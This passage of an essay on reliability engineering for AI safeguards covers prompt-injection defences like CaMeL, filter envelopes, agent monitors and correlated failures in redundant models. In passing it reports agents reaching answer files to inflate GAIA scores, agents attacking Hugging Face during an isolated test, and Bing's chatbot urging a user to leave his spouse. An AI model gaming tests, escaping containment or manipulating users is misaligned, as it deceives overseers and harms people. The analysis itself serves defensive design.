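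The software that enforces the policy can also have weaknesses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the programs are written in a restricted form of Python, and that some of its features make it hard to analyse a program before it runs and to give strong guarantees about where information can flow. It recommends a simpler language designed for security. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines multi-agent systems, where an instruction hidden in one agent's database can spread to another agent.

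The design also makes agents somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under prompt injection, CaMeL was much more secure than three other defences, at what *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls a "comparatively modest utility cost". The difficulty is greatest when the agent has to read something to know what to do. If a user asks it to carry out all the tasks in an email from their boss, the first model can't plan the steps because it isn't allowed to read the email. If it were allowed to, anyone who could forge an email from the boss could control the agent.

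CaMeL wouldn't help the company with its nerve agent filter, because the dangerous request comes from the user, whose instructions the chatbot is supposed to follow. To remove this class of attack by design, the company would need a chatbot that never learned how to make a nerve agent. AISI has seen early evidence that developers can prevent models from learning some harmful abilities, while keeping the harmless ones, by removing certain sources from the training data. It isn't yet clear how precisely this works in practice, and a chatbot that knows ordinary chemistry might still work out some of what its developers removed.

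## When the conditions of use differ from the conditions of the test

A filter's block rate can fall even when nobody is trying to get past it. Suppose the company tests its filter on English messages and then opens the chatbot to users in Indonesia. A few would-be poisoners there will write in Indonesian because they speak it, and the company has no evidence of how well the filter handles Indonesian messages. Byrnes's objection to narrow targets is about changes like this.

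### Byrnes's argument

In a reply to Gooen under *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes describes a car that might be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but 10% or even 0% reliable in cold rain. He argues that engineers can apply a part's success rate to a systematically different environment only if they understand why the part works, and that nobody understands language models that well. He also expects companies to use autonomous AI in environments where nobody can test it safely. On this argument, a 99.99% test result gives little reason to trust autonomous AI in use.

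Engineers don't always need to understand the part, though. A manufacturer with access to a wet road can drive the car on it. Byrnes allows that trial and error is enough for people who can run unlimited low-stakes tests of exactly the thing they care about. The company also doesn't need a theory of the filter if only the operational profile changes, because it can recalculate the overall rate from the separate rates for short and long messages.

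New conditions may also be too rare to matter. Let f be the filter's failure rate on the kinds of demand the company tested, and s the share of demands that are of other kinds. Even if the filter misses every demand of the other kinds,

overall failure rate ≤ f + s

If f and s are both one in 20,000, the filter meets its target of one in 10,000, however badly it handles unfamiliar messages. So Byrnes's premise about understanding applies to environments that engineers can't test in and that supply more than a negligible share of the demands. The filter's present traffic isn't such an environment. Nor is Indonesia, because the company can write test messages in Indonesian before it opens there, and a failed test harms nobody.

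An agent that founds a company and runs it for years is much harder to test. Byrnes expects developers to build such agents because the economic incentive is enormous, and he expects the agents to do things nobody has thought of, in a world that may have changed a great deal. One objection is that AI improves gradually, so developers could learn from each generation's mistakes before building the next. He answers that someone who fears a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere learns little by first testing one a tenth as powerful, then one two tenths as powerful.

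This analogy fits harms that appear only above some threshold and that nobody can undo. Other failures give a warning on a smaller scale. For instance, OpenAI can apply what it learned from its agents' attack on Hugging Face to more capable models. But the incident supports Byrnes's argument too, because the attack happened during a test that was supposed to be isolated.

### How AI agents respond to small changes

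Researchers can't easily measure how well anyone understands language models, but they can slightly change a test's conditions and see whether performance holds. Rabanser and colleagues did this with 15 models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, running code and reading files. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and the researchers used the 26 of its 50 tasks that had no known errors. They ran each task five times. Then they reworded the instructions, adding typos and abbreviations like those of real users, made tools fail at random, and changed formats, such as "14:00" to "2:00 PM". They didn't test deliberate attacks.

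They calculated twelve metrics and grouped them into consistency, predictability, robustness and safety. The table compares the oldest model, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024, with GPT-5.5 from April 2026. The scores come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 and its *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

| | Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
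|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 62.8% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Overall reliability averages the three scores above it and leaves out safety, where an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Most of GPT-5.5's gain comes from predictability, which accounts for about 0.15 of the 0.19 gain on τ-bench and all of the gain on GAIA. Claude 3 Haiku is a small, cheap model, so some of the difference may come from size rather than two years of progress.

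Robustness matters most for Byrnes's argument, and the older model, Claude 3 Haiku, already had a good robustness score on τ-bench. But the score only compares accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under normal ones. Claude 3 Haiku solved about a fifth of the tasks under normal conditions and almost as many after the changes. A weak model can also score well on consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs of a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², so an agent that always fails scores 1, as does one that always succeeds, while one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36.

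Across 15 models, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues call the improvement over 24 months of releases small. How small it looks depends partly on the scale, because the distance to a perfect score has more than halved, from 0.31 to 0.13. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a straight line through their results would reach 100% in three years. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before. In their view, autonomous agents in high-stakes settings need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a separate concern, but the most accurate agent in the study is below 90%.

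On GAIA, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording the instructions did more damage, with 11 agents losing over a tenth of their accuracy. The agent with the best overall score normally solved 68.5% of the questions, but only about 53% after rewording. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern counterintuitive. People who understood these models as well as bridge designers understand steel would presumably have predicted it, so the result supports Byrnes's premise that we lack that understanding. The changes were also mild compared with the harsher conditions a system can meet in use.

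Some of the original GAIA scores depended on conditions that exist only in a test. Princeton checked its setup and found that agents could open a file containing the correct answer and could identify the benchmark from file names. In many cases, an agent went straight to a website that hosted the answers. Princeton closed these routes before calculating the final results. A customer's question has no answer file, so an agent that scores well this way will do worse in use even if nothing else changes.

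### Better scores and better performance in use

Developers might hope that improving one measured kind of reliability will also improve the kinds they can't measure. A Stanford study tested this on more than 500 image models, according to a post by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, written before the standards work for the EU's AI Act. The models identified animal species, cancer in medical images, and types of land use in satellite pictures. The researchers measured how accurate the models were on familiar images and on slightly different ones, how well they detected images unlike anything in training, how well their confidence matched their results, and how well they resisted images that an attacker had altered.

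Nearly every change to the training improved only one of these measures. For example, adding slightly edited copies of the training images made models better at recognising slightly different images, but didn't clearly improve their recognition of unfamiliar ones. The researchers inferred that real-world performance, which they hadn't measured, might not improve either. By the same reasoning, even if the company trained its filter until it caught every misspelt request, the filter might be no better at catching requests in Indonesian.

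Pre-training was the main exception. Models that had first learned a loosely related task did better on all the reliability measures but were slightly less accurate on familiar images. This is less encouraging now, because developers pre-train every large language model, and the agents in the Princeton study still improved unevenly. Their stated confidence has come closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at distinguishing the questions they get right from those they get wrong.

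### Keeping a part within its envelope

Byrnes's car would meet its target if nobody ever drove it off the track. Engineers who can't predict how a part will behave in new conditions can restrict it to the conditions they tested, detect when it leaves them, and have it fall back to a safe state.

Developers of automated vehicles use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which they designed a driving system to work. These can include types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. A driverless taxi might serve only mapped streets in one city and pull over when fog comes in.

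A car inside its domain can still be dangerous when every part works, for example when low sun dazzles a camera that meets its specification. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, while ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without any fault, from the system's limits or from foreseeable misuse. Rabanser and colleagues note that ISO 21448 explicitly addresses unsafe situations that nobody has identified yet. Engineers search for conditions that trigger such hazards, then improve the system or narrow its domain. Nearly every miss by the nerve agent filter is like the camera case, because the filter hasn't malfunctioned when it passes a request in an unfamiliar style.

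The company can estimate how often requests will take forms it has never seen, even though it can't list those forms. If a random sample of n requests contains k forms that occur exactly once, the chance that the next request takes a new form is roughly k/n, which statisticians call the Good–Turing estimate. With 12 such forms in 10,000 requests, about one request in 830 would take a new form. If the filter missed them all, those misses alone would be 12 times what its target allows. The estimate assumes that future requests come from the same population as the sample, so the company can't use a sample from English speakers to estimate the rate in Indonesia.

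The company therefore needs a detector for messages outside the envelope, such as a program that identifies the language. Let s again be the share of demands outside the envelope, m the share of these that the detector misses, and g the filter's failure rate on them. If the chatbot refuses whatever the detector flags,

overall failure rate = (1 − s) × f + s × m × g

Suppose that 5% of messages are outside the envelope, and that the filter misses 40% of these but only one in 20,000 of the others. Without a detector, the filter fails on about 2% of all messages. A detector that catches 99% of the outside messages reduces this to about one in 4,000. To reach one in 10,000, the detector has to catch about 99.74% of them, which gives the company a second narrow target to meet, on messages it knows less about.

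If 5% of ordinary users write in other languages, the restriction will also make the chatbot refuse 5% of harmless messages, 100 times the share that Anthropic's final system flagged. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends "conservative routing" when conditions drift. The company could, for instance, pass Indonesian messages to a smaller chatbot that can't do chemistry. Those users would get worse service but still get answers to most questions.

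The paper also lists signs of drift that a company can monitor. One is a change in the embeddings, the numbers a model computes to represent the meaning of incoming text. Another is an error on a sentinel case. For example, the company could send the filter the same set of messages every day. If the filter misses a message it used to stop, the filter has changed, but this test can't detect a change in how users write. Embeddings may reveal such a change, but they don't show whether the filter can handle it.

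An agent's low confidence is not yet a dependable warning of failure. Rabanser and colleagues measured how often an agent reported higher confidence in a task it solved than in one it failed, where guessing would give 50%. On GAIA, the agents scored between 57% and 80%, and the most accurate agent scored the lowest.

### Which envelopes a company can enforce

A company can enforce an envelope for an AI part if a simple program can check the envelope's limits and the part can stop without causing harm. The filter meets both conditions fairly well. A program can check a message's length and file type exactly and identify its language with few errors, and the chatbot can refuse to answer. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insisted on false claims and became hostile in long conversations, and in one of them it tried to persuade a user to leave his spouse. According to Rabanser and colleagues,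 Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations, which a simple program can also check.

Limits that depend on meaning are much harder to enforce. The company might want to exclude requests disguised as fiction because the filter handles them badly, but it would need another model to recognise them, and that model would have much the same weakness. It is better to include these requests in the envelope, test the filter on them and accept the lower block rate.

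Nobody can list in advance all the conditions that the agent running a company will face. Rabanser and colleagues give this as one reason why they don't calculate a conventional failure rate for agents, which may meet websites, tools and instructions that their designers never listed. Byrnes expects the company's owners to want the agent to invent a new line of business, which it could not do if it stayed within the situations its developers had tested. Stopping may also do harm if the agent is halfway through paying staff or shutting down a chemical plant.

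Even if the owners can't control which situations the agent gets into, they can limit what it does. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends sending every tool call, request for credentials and external message through a separate checkpoint that the agent can't alter. The response to a suspicious action should depend on the risk, ranging from extra logging to a pause for human approval to cutting the agent off. A program can easily enforce a $10,000 limit on each payment but will struggle to recognise that 50 permitted payments add up to a fraud. To catch such patterns, the paper suggests a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, but the monitor would also have to judge situations that nobody has tested.

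### When test results expire

Companies often change their systems, and after any change to a model, prompt, policy, tool or workflow, they have to retest whatever the change affects. A system can also become less reliable when its developers change nothing. In an example from *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a maintenance assistant finds a procedure that has been replaced, presents it as current, and leads a technician to do the wrong thing. Each component appears to have worked on its own. An old test of this assistant would no longer be valid, because the documents it relies on have changed.

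The work needed to retest depends on what has changed. If the company has a new version of the filter but the same users, it can run the new version on the old 29,956 test messages in 50 minutes, as long as nobody has used them in training. But it shouldn't use them to choose among many versions. A filter exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, so if the company tries 20 such filters, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. After choosing, it needs fresh messages to confirm the result.

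Retesting takes more work when the users are new. Before the company opens in Indonesia, it needs almost 30,000 realistic messages in Indonesian, which will take its chemists another 2,500 hours. If it had to replace its messages every month, it would need 15 chemists working full time. A new tool may also require the company to look for hazards again before it decides what to test. If users can upload photographs, for example, a request might reach the chatbot without passing through the filter.

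Engineers save work by retesting only the parts that a change affects, but to do so they have to understand how the parts influence each other. Someone who replaces an aircraft's seats can show that the engines are unaffected. But retraining a filter on Indonesian usually changes numbers throughout its neural network, so the company can't assume that the filter still handles English as before and has to repeat the English tests too.

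The company may not hear of a change if it rents the filter from another developer. Rabanser and colleagues point out that providers update their models frequently and even a small change to a prompt can alter an agent's behaviour. They recommend testing reliability automatically as part of every release. Daily sentinel messages would also help, though a few hundred would reveal only a large drop in the block rate.

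Some AI systems will also change themselves. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* would treat each change such a system keeps as a repair, after which its developers must requalify it. A filter that retrained itself every night could repeat its 50 minutes of tests every morning. An agent that learns continually while running a company can't be requalified this way, because a test of a year's work takes a year, and by then the agent has changed. Its owners could stop it from learning, but Byrnes expects such an agent to depend on intuitions it picks up from long experience in its business.

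## What several reliable parts add up to

Even if the filter's 99.99% figure holds in daily use, the filter is only one part of the company's service. The chatbot's training also makes it refuse many dangerous requests, and the company could add a second filter. The service's overall reliability depends on how these parts work together and whether they fail at the same time.

### Parts that all have to work

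Parts are in series if the system works only when every part works. Suppose an AI agent takes 100 steps to order a laboratory's supplies, and a mistake in any step ruins the order. If mistakes in different steps are independent, the chance of a correct order is the product of the steps' success rates:

R = r_1 × r_2 × … × r_n

If an agent takes 100 steps per order and gets each step right 99% of the time, it gets 0.99^100, or 37%, of its orders right. At 99.99% per step, it gets 99% right. An agent that takes 10,000 steps per order would need 99.9999% per step to do as well.

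As NIST notes, models like this one assume independence, and an agent's mistakes are rarely independent. If it misreads the order form, it may get twenty steps wrong. But there is also a bound that holds however the failures are related. In the worst case, no two mistakes ever fall in the same order, so each one ruins a different order and the failure rates simply add up:

R ≥ 1 − (q_1 + q_2 + … + q_n)

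Here q is a step's failure rate, 1 − r. If each of one hundred steps has a failure rate of 0.01%, the rates add up to 1%, so the agent gets at least 99% of its orders right. If each step is only 99% reliable, the failure rates add up to 100% and the bound guarantees nothing. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) notes that the bound for a system of n parts is zero whenever their average reliability is 1 − 1/n or lower, which is 75% for four parts.

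In the best case, all the mistakes fall in the same few orders, and the agent is as reliable as its weakest step. The agent's reliability is therefore between 0% and 99% with two-nines steps, and between 99% and 99.99% with four-nines steps. I think this is the best mathematical argument for Gooen's very high targets, because a designer with 100 four-nines parts can make a useful claim about the system without first finding out how their failures are related, as a designer with two-nines parts would have to.

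The bound covers only failures of the listed parts, so it excludes harm from interactions between parts that all work. Each part's failure rate has to hold for the inputs it receives inside the system, including slightly wrong results from earlier steps. The company also has to confirm every rate. If it tests each step at 95% confidence, some of the 100 conclusions may well be wrong. To be 95% confident that all of them are right, it needs 99.95% confidence in each, which raises the number of failure-free tests per step from 29,956 to about 76,000.

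Safeguards can be in series too. In Anthropic's two-stage design, a small classifier flags exchanges for a larger one to check, so the pair stops an attack only if both flag it. If each flags 99% of attacks, the pair may stop as few as 98%, because the two may miss different attacks.

### Backups and votes

Parts are in parallel if the system works as long as at least one part works. The system then fails only when all the parts fail at once. If the failures are independent, the chance of this is the product of the failure rates:

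Q = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n

In an example from James Madison University, four parts that work 90%, 80%, 90% and 70% of the time keep a site working 99.94% of the time.

Two filters are in parallel if either can stop a message. If each stops 99% of attacks, the formula gives a combined failure rate of 0.01 × 0.01, or one attack in 10,000, which is the company's target. Each filter would need only 299 failure-free tests instead of 29,956. If the company could rely on this multiplication, it could stack mediocre filters and would have no reason to build a very reliable one.

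A second filter also adds false refusals, because a harmless request now has to get past both. Engineers can limit this by letting the parts vote. If a system needs at least k of n equally reliable parts to be right, and their failures are independent,

R = Σ C(n, i) × r^i × (1 − r)^(n − i), for i from k to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i parts from n. When at least two of three parts must work, the formula gives 3r² − 2r³. The table applies the formula to three independent filters that each miss 1% of attacks and wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless requests.

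| When the chatbot refuses | Attacks that get through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A single filter flags the message | 1% | 0.5% |
| Any of three filters flags it | 0.0001% | 1.5% |
| At least two of three flag it | 0.03% | 0.0075% |
| All three flag it | 3% | 0.00001% |

A vote of two out of three does better than a single filter on both counts. But a vote helps only if the parts are each right more than half the time. Three parts that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time.

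### Failures with a shared cause

Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together for a shared reason, can cancel the benefit of redundancy. Independent failure is a plausible assumption for machines that wear out, since two pumps seldom wear out at the same time. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this assumption does not automatically carry over to software. Programs fail because of design mistakes, and two programmers can make the same mistake.

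The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for this. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures comes from causes that defeat all the parts at once, and that the rest are independent. For two filters that each miss a share q of attacks, the share that both miss is

Q ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If q is 1% and β is 10%, Q is 0.1% plus 0.0081%, so the pair stops 99.89% of attacks. Nearly all the remaining misses are shared, so a third filter with the same β would reduce the miss rate only from 0.108% to 0.1%. Compared with a single filter, the company can't reduce misses by more than a factor of 1/β, however many such filters it adds. Here that factor is 10, or one nine.

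Researchers also measure dependence by the overlap J, the share of cases in which both parts fail among those in which at least one does. For two equally reliable filters, Q = 2qJ / (1 + J). The table shows how different degrees of dependence would affect the company, which expects 100 poisonings a year without a filter.

| Relation between two 99% filters | Attacks that both miss | Combined block rate | Poisonings a year |
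|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.01 |
| A tenth of failures shared | 0.108% | 99.89% | 0.11 |
| Half of failures shared | 0.50% | 99.50% | 0.50 |
| Overlap of 90% | 0.95% | 99.05% | 0.95 |
| Always fail together | 1% | 99% | 1 |

If a tenth of failures are shared (β = 0.1), two 99.9% filters would let through 0.0101% of attacks and almost meet the target. The company can therefore do without a 99.99% filter, but it needs two fairly good ones and a trustworthy value for β.

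Such values usually come from experience. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) notes that most models of common-cause failure rely on operational data. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, works with a national laboratory to maintain a database of such failures, including cases in which parts had defects that would have made them fail if they had been needed. According to the NRC, a greater potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of the risk in its assessments of deficiencies at power plants.

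An AI company has no comparable record for its filters. Shorthill and colleagues stress that engineers should identify what links the parts of a redundant system. For two filters, the likely links are a shared base model, written rules and training examples.

The psychologist James Reason compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. Unless the holes in different slices are in unrelated places, this picture doesn't support the common argument that many imperfect safeguards make a strong defence. One bubble in a block of cheese can leave a hole in several neighbouring slices, and two filters trained on the same examples may likewise fail on the same messages. Attackers also search for messages that get past every safeguard, rather than sending them at random.

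### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, separate people write versions of the same program so that their failures will be independent, and a vote among the versions decides the output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million cases and compared their results with those of a 28th, thoroughly tested program.

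Individually, the programs were very reliable. Of the 27, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. But in 1,255 cases more than one program failed, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

In a million test cases, one Irvine program failed 97 times, slightly better than four nines, and one Virginia program failed 2,297 times. Independent programs with these rates would fail together about 0.2 times in a million cases. These two failed together 94 times, so using the Virginia program as a backup would have prevented only three of the Irvine program's 97 failures. Other pairs never failed together, but nobody could have known which ones before the tests.

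Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of a computer. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Another possibility was that compilers and tests catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If the second explanation also applies to AI filters, the misses that remain after a lot of training and testing may be the ones that other filters share.

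Redundancy still helped. The published counts imply that an average program failed in about 700 of the million cases, while a vote among three programs picked at random would have failed in about 37, assuming a vote fails whenever at least two of its programs fail. That is a nineteenfold improvement, but an engineer who assumed that the programs failed independently would have expected only about one failed vote. Six of the programs never failed, so no vote could have done better than they did.

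Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, which used students, short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines and a single application. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about their work. They had claimed only that the method's reliability may be lower than a calculation based on independence predicts, not that the method is useless. Until there was more evidence, they advised against using it where a failure could endanger lives.

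Engineers can also compare the outputs of two programs without relying on a vote. Knight and Leveson describe the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, which two programs control on separate processors. If the outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects, and the crew can still land safely. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. These designs miss a fault if both programs make the same mistake, but they fail safely when the programs disagree.

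### Copies of one AI model

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program, because language models have made this so much easier. But versions that all come from one model may share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

In a preprint, Bhardwaj and colleagues, who are independent researchers, tested something similar with AI agents. They ran 18,000 missions in which one agent worked on a retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy or checking a customer against a watchlist, and then handed over to a second agent. Conventional code scored both agents. The first agent always used the model mistral-small-24b. The second used the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller model from the same vendor in another 6,000, and a model from a different vendor in the remaining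 6,000.

| Second agent | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both would fail if independent | Overlap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Different model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different model, different vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% | 107 |

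The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It would be 1 if the failures were independent. The smaller model often failed on its own, which lowers its overlap, so the overlap figures don't show that changing the vendor made matters worse. The odds ratio is less sensitive to such differences in ability, and its fall from 131 to 107 is small enough to be chance. Using a different model therefore reduced the dependence, but changing the vendor as well brought no clear further reduction. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried only one model of each kind and warn against basing a purchasing policy on this result.

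A mistake by the first agent can also mislead the second, which might explain part of the overlap. To test this, the researchers gave other groups of agents the same missions without letting them see each other's work. Two copies of one model still failed together in about 83% of the missions in which either failed. A group of three copies that needs at least two to succeed would fail 33.8% of the time if the copies failed independently. A calculation fitted to the measured dependence gives about 37%, compared with 39% for a single copy, so the two extra copies reduce the failure rate very little.

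*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites this experiment as evidence that engineers can't just multiply the reliabilities of agents that share a model. Multiplication makes a system with redundant parts look too safe, but it underestimates the reliability of parts in series, because failures that coincide ruin fewer missions. When both agents used the same model, the product of their success rates was 38%, but both succeeded in 60% of missions.

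The 90% figure is hard to apply to a good filter, because these agents failed more than a third of the time. In a smaller test with Grok 4.5 as the first agent, the two agents failed in only 1.7% and 5.9% of missions, and the overlap was 29%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed in about two missions, but both failed in 33. Rare failures may therefore overlap less than frequent ones and still be far from independent. The models in the main experiment were also mid-sized. They differed in ability as well as origin, so the results can't show which difference reduced the dependence.

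### Three models voting on chemical hazards

A vote among different models did better in the chemical safety experiment by Tunctürk and colleagues. Three models read the same page about a substance, and a program kept every hazard statement that at least two of them reported. The result could still be correct when two models were wrong, as long as they missed different statements. The researchers estimated how likely the vote was to fail, both from the three models' separate results and from the outcomes of the votes.

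| | Failed runs | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, from the separate results | not counted | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, from the observed votes | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures and was far more reliable than the weakest model, but it was not clearly better than GPT-5-mini. Tunctürk and colleagues advise designers to compare a redundant system with its best member instead of the average one, since a designer could use the best member alone. A vote is still useful when the designer doesn't know in advance which model is best.

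The experiment provides little evidence about whether the models' failures depend on each other. If the two weaker models, Gemini and Qwen, had failed independently, about three runs should have contained failures by both, and none did. But of the seven substances with several hazard statements, Gemini failed on only one and Qwen on three. If chance alone had decided which substances each model failed on, the probability of no overlap would have been 4/7.

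The program that counts the votes can also fail. If it does so with probability v, and at least two models fail with probability Φ, the system's failure probability is

Q = v + (1 − v) × Φ

Adding models can reduce Φ but not v, so the system can never be more reliable than its voter. If the voter fails 5% of the time, the estimated failure rate for the whole system rises to between 8.3% and 10.8%, and most of the advantage over Gemini disappears. The only failed vote in the experiment also came from how the program combined the answers. A technical error had removed Gemini's answer, so the two remaining models had to agree, and one of them missed a hazard statement.

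Adding copies of the last stage doesn't protect against errors from earlier stages. If the pipeline gives all three models the page for the wrong substance, they may all read it correctly and agree on the wrong hazards. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sending disagreements to a human reviewer, whose own failure rate would then be part of the calculation.

### What a designer may claim

A designer who has measured each part's reliability, but not how the parts' failures are related, can claim only the worst-case figure for the system. The table compares this with the figure for independent failures.

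| System | If failures are independent | Guaranteed without any assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 100 parts in series, 99% each | 37% | 0% |
| 100 parts in series, 99.99% each | 99% | 99% |
| Two parts in parallel, 99% each | 99.99% | 99% |
| Two parts in parallel, 99.99% each | 99.999999% | 99.99% |
| Two-out-of-three vote, 99% each | 99.97% | 98.5% |
| Two-out-of-three vote, 99.99% each | 99.999997% | 99.985% |

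A backup doesn't improve the figure in the last column, because the two parts might always fail together. A vote can be less reliable than a single part. If each of the three possible pairs of parts fails together 0.5% of the time, each part fails 1% of the time but the vote fails 1.5% of the time. High targets for the parts therefore protect the designer in every arrangement. The company can claim 99.99% for its service if one filter reaches that figure and can stop a message by itself, whatever the other safeguards do.

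The company can claim more if it sends the same messages to both filters and counts how many get past both. Suppose it sends 10,000 messages, each filter misses 100, and 10 get past both. If the filters' misses were independent, only one message would be expected to get past both. Even with 10 shared misses, the company can say with 95% confidence that the pair stops at least 99.83% of such messages, up from the 99% or less it could claim before.

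But to claim 99.99% for the pair by testing the filters together, the company needs 29,956 messages without both filters missing the same one, as many as it would need to test a single 99.99% filter. Testing each filter on 299 messages is enough only if we assume that the filters fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify this assumption for separately written programs at the extreme reliability that aircraft need. They also don't consider the subjective arguments for it strong enough.

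Partial measurements help when nobody can test the whole system at once. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave 717 missions to four copies of one model, and all four succeeded in 53.3%. They then calculated how low the success rate for all four could be, at 95% confidence, given less complete data. The success rates of single agents and pairs gave a lower bound of only 24.6%, and adding the rates for groups of three raised it to 41.2%. Counting the missions in which all four succeeded would give a lower bound of about 50%, so a company that can test the complete system should do so.

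They advise against filling the gaps with a standard statistical model of dependence. In a simulation with three parts, such a model matched the success rates of every single part and every pair, but implied that all three would succeed 39% of the time when the true figure was 33%. The lower limit it gave was correct in 36% of trials with 250 simulated missions and in only 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the estimate around the wrong figure.

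Any such guarantee applies only to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of parts that the researchers tested. Suppose the company's first filter misses 1% of attacks, and its second misses 2% overall but 5% of those that the first one misses. Together they let through 0.05% of attacks. The company then replaces the second filter with one that misses 1% overall but 30% of those that the first one misses. The new filter does better on its own narrow target because it misses half as many attacks overall, but the pair now lets through 0.3%, six times as many as before.

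## Accidents in which every part met its specification

An engineer who combines failure rates counts only harm that starts with a failed part. The dozen chemistry questions that together yield a nerve agent recipe get past the company's filter without any part failing, and they would get past additional filters in the same way.

Nancy Leveson of MIT, who ran the 27-program experiment with John Knight, built a theory of safety around cases like this. Leveson (2004), in *Software System Safety*, distinguishes accidents caused by failed components from system accidents, which arise from interactions among components that may all be working. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) is the main statement of the theory. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* quotes its central claim, that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", and her view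 that engineers must control safety at the level of the whole system.

Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control rather than of preventing failures, as Electronic Design's *Why Current Safety Analysis Methods Fail at Covering Lethal System Designs* explains. A controller, which may be a program, a person or an organisation, gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses commands using a process model, which is its stored picture of the process's state. If the model is wrong or the controller's rules leave out a dangerous situation, the controller can cause an accident while working exactly as designed. In an example published by IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology, a computer opens a chemical reactor's catalyst valve when the water valve isn't open. This can happen without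 a fault in the computer or either valve.

### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander stopped transmitting as planned before it entered the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999, and NASA never heard from it again. JPL, the laboratory that managed the mission, appointed a board to investigate. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) traces the probable cause to the software that shut down the engines. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board couldn't exclude other causes, but it had little doubt about this one.

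Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. One leg's signal was enough, in case another leg's sensor missed the ground. JPL reconstructed the probable sequence:

1. At about 1,500 metres the legs folded out, and the movement made at least one sensor briefly signal a touchdown.
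2. The software was already reading every sensor each 10 milliseconds. After two positive readings in a row, it recorded a touchdown for that leg.
3. At 40 metres the software checked for sensors stuck in the "on" position. The false signal had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensor passed.
4. The software was now free to act on a touchdown. It still had the false one on record, so it shut down the engines, and the lander hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour.

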